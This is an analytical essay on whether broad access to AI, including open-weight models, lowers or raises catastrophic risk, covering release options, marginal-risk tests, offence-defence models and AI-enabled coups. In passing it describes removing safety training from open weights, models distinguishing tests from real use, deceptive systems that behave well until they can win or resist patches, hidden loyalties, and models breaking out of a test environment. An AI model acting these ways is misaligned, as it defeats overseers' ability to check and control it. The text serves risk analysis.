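# Does Broad Participation in AI Reduce Catastrophic Risk?

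## What broad participation in AI means and which risks it might reduce

Broad participation in artificial intelligence (AI) means that many people, organisations and countries, rather than a handful of companies and governments, use capable AI systems, understand them and help set the rules for them. Some supporters regard it as a safety measure because they expect a world in which most people can defend themselves with AI to be harder to harm than one in which a few firms hold the best systems. Critics answer that wide access also equips attackers, who may use the technology sooner than defenders do. The dispute is sharpest over catastrophic risk, which is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or an irreversible seizure of power.

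The debate concerns general-purpose AI models, which are programs that write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. A developer trains such a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model performs well. The weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model, so much of the argument is about who can get the weights.

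### Access, competence and a say in the rules

"Participation" in AI can mean three things, each of which can exist without the others. Broad access means that most people and organisations can use a capable AI model, through a service or by downloading it. Inclusive technical competence means that many organisations across many countries have the skills, staff and computing power to understand AI, test it and use it for defence. Participation in governance means that states, experts or members of the public have a say in the rules for AI, whether or not they can use the models.

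Suppose a hospital wants to search its own software for weaknesses before criminals do. It can download a leading model for free, but running the model is expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the specialised chips for two of the strongest downloadable models of early 2025 at roughly $200,000 and $256,000, before servers, electricity and staff. For GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. The hospital could rent the machines instead, but it would still need someone to set the model up, judge which of its findings are real and repair the software without interrupting work on the wards. Without such people, it has access to the model but lacks the competence to use it. Others have the competence but lack access, such as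 a skilled security researcher whom a developer turns away from a restricted model.

Countries can also have a say in the rules for AI without using it much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that AI adoption is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, yet Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all nominated members of the panel that advised on the report. The panel gave only technical feedback, so it offered these countries a limited say.

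Increasing one kind of participation in AI can reduce another. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found companies using "democratisation" for four goals: broadening who uses AI, who develops it, who profits from it, and who controls its governance. A public that gains control may vote to restrict use. Their example is a drug-discovery tool, which few people need and which a malicious user could use to design poisons. A society can share the medicines without sharing the tool. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) likewise reserves "democratic" for collective decision-making and does not call a model democratic just because it is open and accessible.

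### From closed models to open weights

Developers can release a model in several ways between keeping it secret and publishing everything. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges these along a scale, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar one. The table combines the two scales.

| Form of release | What a user can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, outside the developer's own staff | Control every use |
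| Vetted access | Selected partners test or use the model on agreed terms | Choose the users, watch them, withdraw access |
| Hosted application | Put questions to the model through a website or app | Monitor, filter, suspend accounts, repair faults for everyone at once |
| Programming interface (API) | Build the model into other software; sometimes fine-tune it, that is, train it further on new examples | The same, and limit the rate of requests |
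| Open weights | Download, run offline, modify, copy and pass on the model | Publish updates and licence terms, which users can ignore |
| Fully open | All of that, and study the training data and code | The same as with open weights |

A closed model runs only on servers its developer controls or authorises, so a model offered through a programming interface is still closed. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what users do with it or recall the weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again. Licences are a weak substitute for the developer's control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

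Open weights also let users remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can undo that training with a small number of harmful examples, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai. Unskilled users don't have to do this themselves, since a professional team can strip the safeguards and post the altered model for everybody. However, the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that Tse and colleagues think the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The same requirements also keep a hospital from running these models.

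Developers can lose control of closed models as well. Tse and colleagues note that customers have used fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of hosted models. Solaiman reports that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service. The weights of Meta's language model LLaMA also leaked, about a week after Meta had limited them to approved researchers and similar applicants.

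Some developers try to get the benefits of openness with less of the danger through staged access, releasing a model to vetted defenders first and to wider groups later. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights because the model had become better at finding security weaknesses than the company had planned. Vetted security partners examined it in controlled settings, and wider access followed. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, after which it could no longer choose who used the model.

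Restrictions on closed models also lose their effect when open-weight models catch up. The time this takes is called the capability lag. Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year in February 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, puts it at only several months. A company that keeps a dangerous ability on its own servers therefore delays wider access to it by only months, unless the makers of open-weight models withhold that ability too.

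### The harms at issue

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts the dangers of AI largely by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, a person intends it, such as a hacker who directs a model against critical infrastructure. Badly designed systems do damage that nobody intended. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. A rogue AI acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and outside their control. The paper uses the broader term "misalignment", which also covers a model that knowingly gives its overseers wrong answers convincing enough to pass their checks. Real cases may combine these dangers. For example, a rogue system could recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the company that holds them.

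Reducing one of these risks can increase another. A model that reliably does what its user wants is less likely to go rogue, but it is also more useful to a user who wants to kill people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI follow human intentions plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think techniques that avoid this are possible in principle.

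Whoever controls the best models, whether a company's leadership or a government, could also use them to seize power and keep it, even without an outside attacker or a disobedient machine. Restricting access does not protect against this, since the threat comes from the people who control the models. Solaiman put the tradeoff between spreading power and limiting misuse at the centre of every release decision. This tradeoff is the main reason broad access is a hard question even for someone who cares only about catastrophes.

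Most research on open release deals with misuse. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than closed release does. Nobody has shown that open weights make loss of control less likely, either. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a broader study by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), concluded that malicious use, the removal of humans from decisions and the emergence of abilities developers had not foreseen all become more likely as access widens. It relied on expert judgement gathered through working groups, interviews and a survey rather than on measurement.

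### How participation could lower the risk

Participation might reduce these dangers in four ways, each with its own advocates. Defenders who have the same AI as attackers can find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The more people examine a model, the more likely one of them is to notice a dangerous flaw. If many groups have capable AI, no single group can easily dominate the others. When many states and developers share the same rules, each has less reason to race ahead or to move its work to wherever the rules are weakest.

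These effects depend on different kinds of participation. Defenders need competence as well as access to match attackers, as the hospital example shows. Finding flaws requires skilled testers who can examine the model closely, but not necessarily millions of users. To check a dominant company or state, others need AI that it cannot switch off, which is a reason to favor open weights. Shared rules don't require access to the models, and wide access may even undermine them. The IST study warns that many leading developers competing at once could be tempted to cut corners if they expect the winner to take everything.

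### Measuring what a release adds

Whether equal tools favour the defender depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much an attacker gains from a technology compared with a defender who also has it. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) think attackers often have the easier task. An attacker can exploit an existing weakness, while defenders have to coordinate, cover many systems and keep adapting. They add that people without technical knowledge or a good internet connection may be unable to defend themselves with AI but remain targets. The balance differs from field to field. In software, it depends largely on repair capacity, which is how fast defenders can fix known weaknesses. In biology, Bengio and colleagues cite a study that finds that attackers already have the advantage.

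Researchers measure AI's effect on a single user as uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that in studies of weapons and cyberattacks, the person without AI can typically still search the internet. A novice may get a large uplift from AI and still be far from able to build a working weapon.

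The corresponding idea for a whole release is marginal risk, the risk that the release adds to what is already possible with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test for open-weight models. An analyst first identifies the threat and the likely attacker, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that open models add, estimates how easily new defences could address it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

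Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven published analyses of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons. They judged six incomplete because none of the six showed an added risk, but they did not call them wrong. In their own two assessments, they found the added risk low for automated discovery of software weaknesses and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The finding on software weaknesses is now dated. It assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that the balance would not shift dramatically as models improved, and more than two years later Z.ai decided to hold back a model over exactly this ability. The test also has gaps, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and Kapoor and colleagues set aside AI takeover as speculative.

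Estimates of the risk a new model adds depend heavily on what it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with one that already contains the most dangerous models available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. Suppose that five releases in a row each raise the yearly chance of some disaster by one percentage point. Each release may look tolerable compared with the one before it, but after the fifth, the chance is five points higher than it was before the first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Company policy can contribute to it. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), some developers allow themselves weaker safeguards once a competitor has released a similar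 model with weaker ones.

The size of the starting risk matters too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody can directly measure the effect of broad access on catastrophes, because catastrophes are rare. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of one so far as evidence of safety. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were one in fifty every year, there would still be about a 90% chance of five years passing without one. There is also no comparison group, because an open release reaches the whole world at once. Attacks deterred by good defences seldom leave a record.

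Researchers therefore study smaller harms, or single steps toward a large one, such as whether a novice performs better in a laboratory with AI, whether a model can find a flaw in a program, or how quickly the program's maintainers repair it. These results are informative only if the step studied is the one that holds attackers back. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, in which case a model that supplies it adds less danger than its test answers imply. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so an evaluation can also miss a dangerous ability.

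Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave society exposed. Open weights make the dilemma worse because developers cannot withdraw a released model, even if proof of harm emerges.

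## The argument for distributing AI widely and the objections to it

### From OpenAI's founding to the open-weights letter

OpenAI's founders argued early on that many AI systems are safer than a few. When they launched the company as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, they wrote in the announcement, which Conn reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (2015), that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Founders Elon Musk and Sam Altman explained why in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Musk thought many AIs were probably better than a small number. Levy asked whether publishing the work would also help a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried more about a single AI far more powerful than everything else, because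 nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

Within a week of OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) argued in *Should AI Be Open?* that its founders were worried about the wrong danger. He would count it as a victory if anybody could control the first superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her system for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes her methods before she has finished testing, Dr. Amoral can run them at once. Openness therefore lets "the most careless person in the world" decide how soon the system is run.

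This objection assumes a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. It also assumes that it is hard to make such a system do what its makers intend. Alexander agreed that if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, sharing it would help to prevent a monopoly.

The essay soon reached OpenAI. According to Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, emailed Musk in January 2016 to warn that open-sourcing AI was no panacea. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that the email linked to Alexander's essay and that Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, replied that it would make sense to become less open as they neared building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that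 it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". Two months later another founder, Greg Brockman, told Musk that many agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check, but that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

The founders thus distinguished quite early between letting people use AI and giving them the means to build it. When Musk later sued OpenAI, the company published Sutskever's email and pointed to the hundreds of millions of people who used its free service, though the model behind it was closed (OpenAI, 2024).

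Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued specifically for open weights in July 2024, when his company released a new generation of its Llama models. According to TIME, he said openness would reduce accidental harm because more people could examine and improve a model. To counter deliberate misuse, he said governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to check smaller bad actors, as long as everyone had models of a similar generation. Altman's argument had relied instead on good people outnumbering bad actors.

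By 2026 much of the technology industry agreed with him. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signatories argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. They also acknowledged "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions of open models are hard to trace.

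Zuckerberg published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August. He thinks safety will come from a balance of power among people who all have superintelligent assistants, and that no single machine could be benevolent to everyone because people's values conflict. However, Meta does not release everything it builds. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Meta trained its new Glimmer models with the help of Muse Spark, a larger proprietary system.

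### The argument and the interests behind it

Put together, these statements amount to an argument with five premises:

1. Powerful AI will spread whatever any one developer does.
2. People who mean well far outnumber people who want to do harm.
3. When both sides have equally good AI, defenders gain more than attackers.
4. Many AI systems will stay independent enough to check one another.
5. Control of the best AI by a few people is itself a catastrophic danger.

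The case for broad access does not depend on all five. Someone who fears a seizure of power above everything else could favour broad access even while accepting that it helps attackers. But for someone who cares mainly about terrorism, the case holds only if defenders have the advantage when both sides have the same tools, or at least if withholding the tools would be futile.

Most of the parties would also profit from winning the dispute. Nvidia sells more chips when more models are in use, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and were preparing to go public (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*). Zuckerberg has said that Meta's business does not rely on selling such access (quoted in Fortune, 2025), and the company wants the legal freedom to train on rivals' outputs. Musk, who sued OpenAI over its turn to profit, runs a for-profit competitor (Axios,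 *The death of AI idealism*, 2026). These interests predict positions only roughly, since OpenAI and Google signed the letter although they offer mostly closed models.

### Whether powerful AI will spread anyway

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost definitely could not be stopped from developing AI. Zuckerberg made a similar claim about distribution in 2024, arguing that China would steal the weights of closed models because most technology companies cannot keep its spies out. He thought secrecy would therefore mainly deprive start-ups and universities. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg's answer to the theft of advanced AI was to give it away for free. Miotti has a point, because a spy agency that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, whereas a release also reaches criminals and terrorists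 who could never have stolen it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes that governments can slow the spread. In a statement Anthropic published in late July 2026, he proposed tighter controls on advanced chips and action against industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but that they cannot overtake it without American chips. Zuckerberg wants to protect distillation, but in the Meta essay he also supports export controls on chips, says they have slowed foreign laboratories, and calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". If a two-month lead matters that much between nations, a two-month delay should also help people who are repairing software or preparing vaccines.

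Spreading AI faster also makes the race between developers closer, a risk Nick Bostrom described in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He was mainly discussing the publication of algorithms and source code, which helps rivals build their own AI more than publishing finished weights does. Once everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them stay close to the front. Suppose the leader needs six months to install and test controls after its system works. It can take that time if it has a long lead, but in a close race the delay would let a less careful developer overtake it. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

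So the premise holds, but in a weaker form than its proponents usually claim. Withholding a model still gives defenders some extra months, and how much that time helps depends on how they use it.

### Whether it matters that most users mean well

Hardly anyone disputes that most people are not murderers, but critics doubt that the majority can do much about the few who are. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute compares Zuckerberg's position to the belief that good people with guns will stop bad people with guns, extended to 8.3 billion people with very big guns. Cold War strategists spent careers looking for a stable balance between two nuclear powers, and Wroe sees no assurance that one exists among billions of people.

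As a rough illustration, suppose a billion people use a model, one in a million of them wants to cause mass death, and one in a thousand of those would succeed with its help. The expected number of successful attacks is then one. The other 999,999,000 users, however well-meaning, reduce that number only if what they do with AI makes attacks harder.

The number of attackers who are both willing and able may be much smaller than in this example. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Alexander notes that the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero. Zuckerberg observes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. But these attackers worked without capable AI, which might remedy their incompetence.

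People who mean no harm are also a risk. Alexander's Dr. Amoral is merely in a hurry, and there may be many more people like him than there are terrorists.

### Whether equal tools favour defenders

Zuckerberg supports this premise with two thought experiments. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases they didn't deserve to win, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. If one person had a superintelligent hacker, few systems would be safe, but if everyone had one, people would use it to secure their own systems. The first case is a poor guide to catastrophes because a court has a judge, fixed rules and usually a right of appeal. The second is more relevant to catastrophic risk, and its outcome depends on whether people fix security holes as fast as attackers find them.

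Amodei rejects the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it at least as likely to help attackers more. His main example is biology, where he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. The letter's signatories were somewhat more cautious than his summary implies, since they wrote only that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models. Neither side offered measurements in these texts.

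Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with exemptions for weaker ones. He does not want to ban open weights, but the tests might still stop the strongest open models. Anthropic calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Astral Codex Ten describes the statement as ambiguous because the industry expects open models to acquire dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

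Zuckerberg no longer relies on everyone having equal tools. In the Meta essay he writes that defenders must always have the greater share of power and resources. He expects them to have more computing power to run the same models, and sometimes better models. He wants laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that its engineers can find and repair weaknesses before the public release. He also allows for "some period of advantage" in using them. This resembles staged access, although he insists that it should barely delay anyone else. The arrangement also favours governments and rich institutions. Hamza Chaudhry, a policy specialist from Pakistan at the Future of Life Institute, told TIME in 2024 that AI-powered attacks are far more dangerous for countries with young institutions and few resources.

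On biology, Zuckerberg asks for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He would control the physical production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and speed up the approval of new treatments. If harmful cases appeared, he would change the strategy. Wroe thinks this exempts biology from the strategy, and asks why a strategy that fails for the most dangerous use should work for hacking. Wroe somewhat overstates the concession, since Zuckerberg still wants people to have the scientific capabilities and only adds other barriers. The promise to change the strategy after harmful cases appear is the weaker part of Zuckerberg's plan. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column whose writer discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a harm that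 leaves no chance to try again, such as an engineered pandemic.

Timing is a difficulty even in computer security, where his case is stronger. He expects widely available AI to make systems safer "over time", but he is certain of this only once AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure. Wroe replies that the world would first have to get through a period of attacks that could permanently spoil the outcome. Events so far have not settled the disagreement, and both sides cite the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI's models broke in, and Hugging Face then investigated with open models because closed ones refused to help.

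### Whether many AI systems would check one another

Equal access to AI protects people from rogue systems only if the systems are independent enough that some resist when others go wrong. Zuckerberg envisions agents that serve different people and compete like businesses, and several leading laboratories whose models have different values.

Bostrom raised several objections to this kind of argument years earlier. Copies or slight modifications of one model may all have the same flaw. Openness could make this more likely, because developers who can reuse each other's code have less reason to write their own. Different systems can also fail together. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, very simple trading programs interacted in ways nobody had expected. More capable agents might also find ways to coordinate. And AIs that compete with each other won't necessarily do so on humanity's behalf. Bostrom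 points out that rivalry among modern humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them.

He suggested that a balance might work if AIs with different goals competed for human customers, none of them were strong enough to seize control alone or in a coalition, and a state were powerful enough to enforce the law among them. Without such a state, he thought, people might resemble the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which hoped to survive by siding with whichever great power won.

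Zuckerberg also argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise their agents, developers must have solved the problem of aligning AI with individuals. But people can only judge the behaviour they see, so widespread use would not expose a system that deliberately behaved well until it could win. In 2015 Alexander pointed out that tens of millions of people tested Google Maps every day and that it still occasionally suggested driving into a canyon. Google could patch the program, but a system more powerful than its makers might resist the patch.

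Zuckerberg's most damaging concession in the Meta essay is that an AI working on its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, or more. With a hundredfold advantage, that AI could match everyone else combined using about 1% of the world's computing power, and exceed them with slightly more.

He hopes that several laboratories will reach this stage at about the same time. He also wants companies to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting the "significant majority" of that capacity to people's own goals. But holding 90% of the chips would not preserve a balance if the other 10% were a hundred times as productive, unless the improvements reached everybody else quickly. He says that companies copy innovations within months, but a self-improving system could use those months to make more of them. He adds that laboratories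 should watch the objectives of such a system and coordinate if it shows harmful behaviour. This precaution is sensible, but it relies on control by the developers rather than a balance among users.

### The danger of concentrated control

The premise about concentrated power can support broad access even if defenders do not have the advantage. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to run the state, and those people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this check once it surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack.

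*AI-enabled coups* describes three ways AI could make a coup possible. Leaders could replace the people they depend on with an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that others then trust, so a system bought by a ministry would secretly serve someone at the company that made it. A few people could also have exclusive access to the abilities a coup requires, and keep adding to their power until they were ready. The paper lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and says coups could happen in established democracies too.

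Alexander had been much less worried about this in 2015 because he expected the government to notice a company becoming too powerful and regulate it or break it up. That safeguard fails if the head of government is the plotter, or if officials rely on AI advice from the company they are supposed to restrain.

Zuckerberg calls laboratories that train powerful models and keep them for themselves "the most dangerous scenario", because no other system could check theirs. By August 2026 some laboratories were already holding models back for a time. Platformer reported that OpenAI was only then releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to selected cyber defenders, and that Anthropic had run a similar programme with Mythos. OpenAI also slowed the release of a newer model, Astra, which may have reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Such delays can leave everyone else with weaker models than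 the laboratories have, but they also support the case against Zuckerberg's remedy of distributing AI widely. Altman said that OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available and needed more time to do so safely, and an immediate release would have exposed everyone to the danger.

A company can also restrict its own use of a model. OpenAI announced that it had paused internal work with Astra wherever its security controls fell short of a new standard, and Platformer described this as the first public announcement of its kind. Internal use also carries risks. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment.

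The remedies that Davidson and colleagues recommend fall well short of letting everyone download the models. They want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A legislature, a court system and a few rival companies with comparable models might prevent a coup about as well as a billion users could, and far fewer terrorists would have the same tools. Wroe similarly accuses Zuckerberg of presenting a false choice, and writes that the alternative to unrestricted distribution is regulation by accountable, elected governments. But heads of state are among the likely plotters, so regulation works only if the government does not have sole control of the best systems.

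Open weights may also spread power less evenly than their supporters hope. Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits of AI. But he argued that when everyone has the same algorithms, influence depends more on computing power, which the wealthy and powerful already have. He also argued that if some technology heavily favours attackers, preventing its use may require strong global coordination, which is harder when many independent actors hold advanced AI. On balance, he judged that these political effects of openness raise existential risk. He still favoured openness about safety methods and developers' goals, and wanted outsiders to take part in safety work.

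Openness in democracies also does little to constrain dictatorships. Amodei worries most that an authoritarian state would train an AI in secret and give it only to its army and security services.

Zuckerberg accepts that there are ways to limit his own power besides giving people access. He writes that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed, and that Meta's independent directors will approve its safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. This is a modest form of participation in governance, because Zuckerberg controls the company and the billions of people who are to receive agents get no vote on the releases.

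### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander, who had opposed OpenAI's original plan, wrote in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that he was neutral on open weights. He explains that he and other early critics did not know how much depends on computing power and training. They expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and let anybody become a frontier laboratory. People who download a model today can use it, but he thinks they cannot improve it much. Because the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones, their developers would have time to warn of a danger and prepare for it if they could control their own systems, which he believes nobody currently knows how to do.

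For misuse, he relies on the political reaction to early harm. Societies resist preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first one, so he would put political effort into prevention only where the first warning would come too late. He includes takeover by a superintelligence, because the superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks criminal hacking is different, since governments would ban open weights long before the damage became unbearable. He reasons similarly about biological attacks: AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and an early attack that killed a couple of people would be enough to bring about a ban.

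The main weakness of this approach, which Alexander acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so quickly that nobody may attempt an attack before the danger grows from small to enormous. He does not address the problem that a ban after the first attack would not remove the models people had already downloaded, which makes waiting safer for closed models than for open ones. He also doubts the optimists' forecast and would be shocked if defenders prevented even a small disaster, but he thinks the benefits of open weights justify letting them try.

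### Which premises evidence can test

Much of this dispute is about facts and predictions. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. It compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, each with one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion, and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about causes, and seldom from values. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether the world could recover from a failure.

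Podcast guests don't represent everyone in the debate about access, but the five premises have a similar character. Evidence can partly test each one, and the rest depends on future systems. The choice between a higher risk of attacks by strangers and a higher risk of lasting dictatorship also involves values, which experiments can't settle.

| Premise | What researchers can test now | What remains a forecast |
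|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI will spread anyway | How long open models take to match closed ones, and whether chip controls lengthen the delay | Whether the delay shrinks or grows as training becomes more expensive |
| Well-meaning users outnumber malicious ones | How often people attempt serious misuse, and how far AI raises a novice's chance of success | Whether one success could cause a catastrophe |
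| Equal tools favour defence | Field by field, whether attackers or defenders gain more, and how quickly defenders make repairs | Whether the balance holds as models improve |
| AI systems will check one another | Whether different models make the same mistakes, and whether they report or assist a misbehaving one | Whether systems far more capable than people would stay independent |
| Concentrated control is a catastrophic danger | Who has access to the strongest models, and whether audits can find hidden loyalties | How likely a seizure of power is, and how many holders of AI it would take to prevent one |

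## Formal models of when wider access lowers or raises risk

Whether equal tools favour defenders may depend on how good the tools are. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more but the ratio of their investments stays the same. In its models of cyberattack and invasion, attackers benefit at first as investment grows, but further growth benefits defenders.

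### When both sides get better tools

The cyberattack model concerns "zero-days", which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders do not. A system contains N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, and each side searches at random and independently of the other. Nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and a flaw is useless to attackers once defenders have found it. Defenders miss a share (N − D)/N of the flaws, so attackers can expect to hold A × (N − D)/N usable ones. For a system with 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

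| Flaws attackers find | Flaws defenders find | Usable flaws attackers hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 1 |
| 90 | 10 | 81 |

With poor tools, attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws, so attackers can use most of what they find. As both sides improve, attackers do better until each side finds half the flaws. After that, attackers do worse because defenders find most of the flaws too. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "OD-scaling", for offensive-then-defensive.

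In the model, the best outcome is for only the defenders to have good tools, which leaves attackers with one usable flaw instead of nine. But if attackers steal the tools or build their own while most defenders go without, the attackers have 81. So the model supports broad access mainly where nobody can equip the defenders without also equipping the attackers, or where attackers will get the tools anyway.

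The same pattern appears in their model of a ground invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of troops, and attackers need more than twice the defenders' strength at a point to break through. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly, while the attackers concentrate. If each army has two units, 1.2 units of attackers get through. If each has four, 0.8 get through, and if each has five or more, none do.

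Garfinkel and Dafoe give four properties that together produce this pattern. A fully defended point is safe, and defenders who invest enough can fully defend every point. Defenders who invest less leave gaps that attackers can use. An attack fails overall if it fails at every point.

Missile defence probably lacks one of these properties, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If each interceptor stops its target 90% of the time, a ship that fires ten at ten incoming missiles can expect one to get through. With a hundred on each side, it can expect ten to get through. Equal growth on both sides therefore keeps favouring the attacker. Whether AI helps defenders in the long run thus depends on whether they can cover everything an attacker might exploit. Defenders could conceivably do this for the flaws in a program. Covering every pathogen, a case Garfinkel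 and Dafoe left to later work, looks harder unless a general measure works against most of them.

They also discussed automated tools for finding flaws and judged their short-term effect ambiguous. Better tools help both sides find more flaws, which helps attackers at first. But the tools may also lead both sides to the same flaws, which helps defenders. They thought defenders would clearly win in the long run if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers introduced new ones.

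However, defenders may not fix every flaw they find. If they repair only a share r of them, attackers hold A × (N − rD)/N usable flaws. When r is one half, attackers hold 9.5 if both sides find 10 flaws, 37.5 if both find 50, and 50 if both find all 100, so better tools never start to favour the defenders. Even if defenders repair 80%, perfect tools leave attackers with 20 usable flaws, about twice as many as when both sides find only 10. Repair capacity can therefore matter more than access to the model.

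### Who gains from published knowledge

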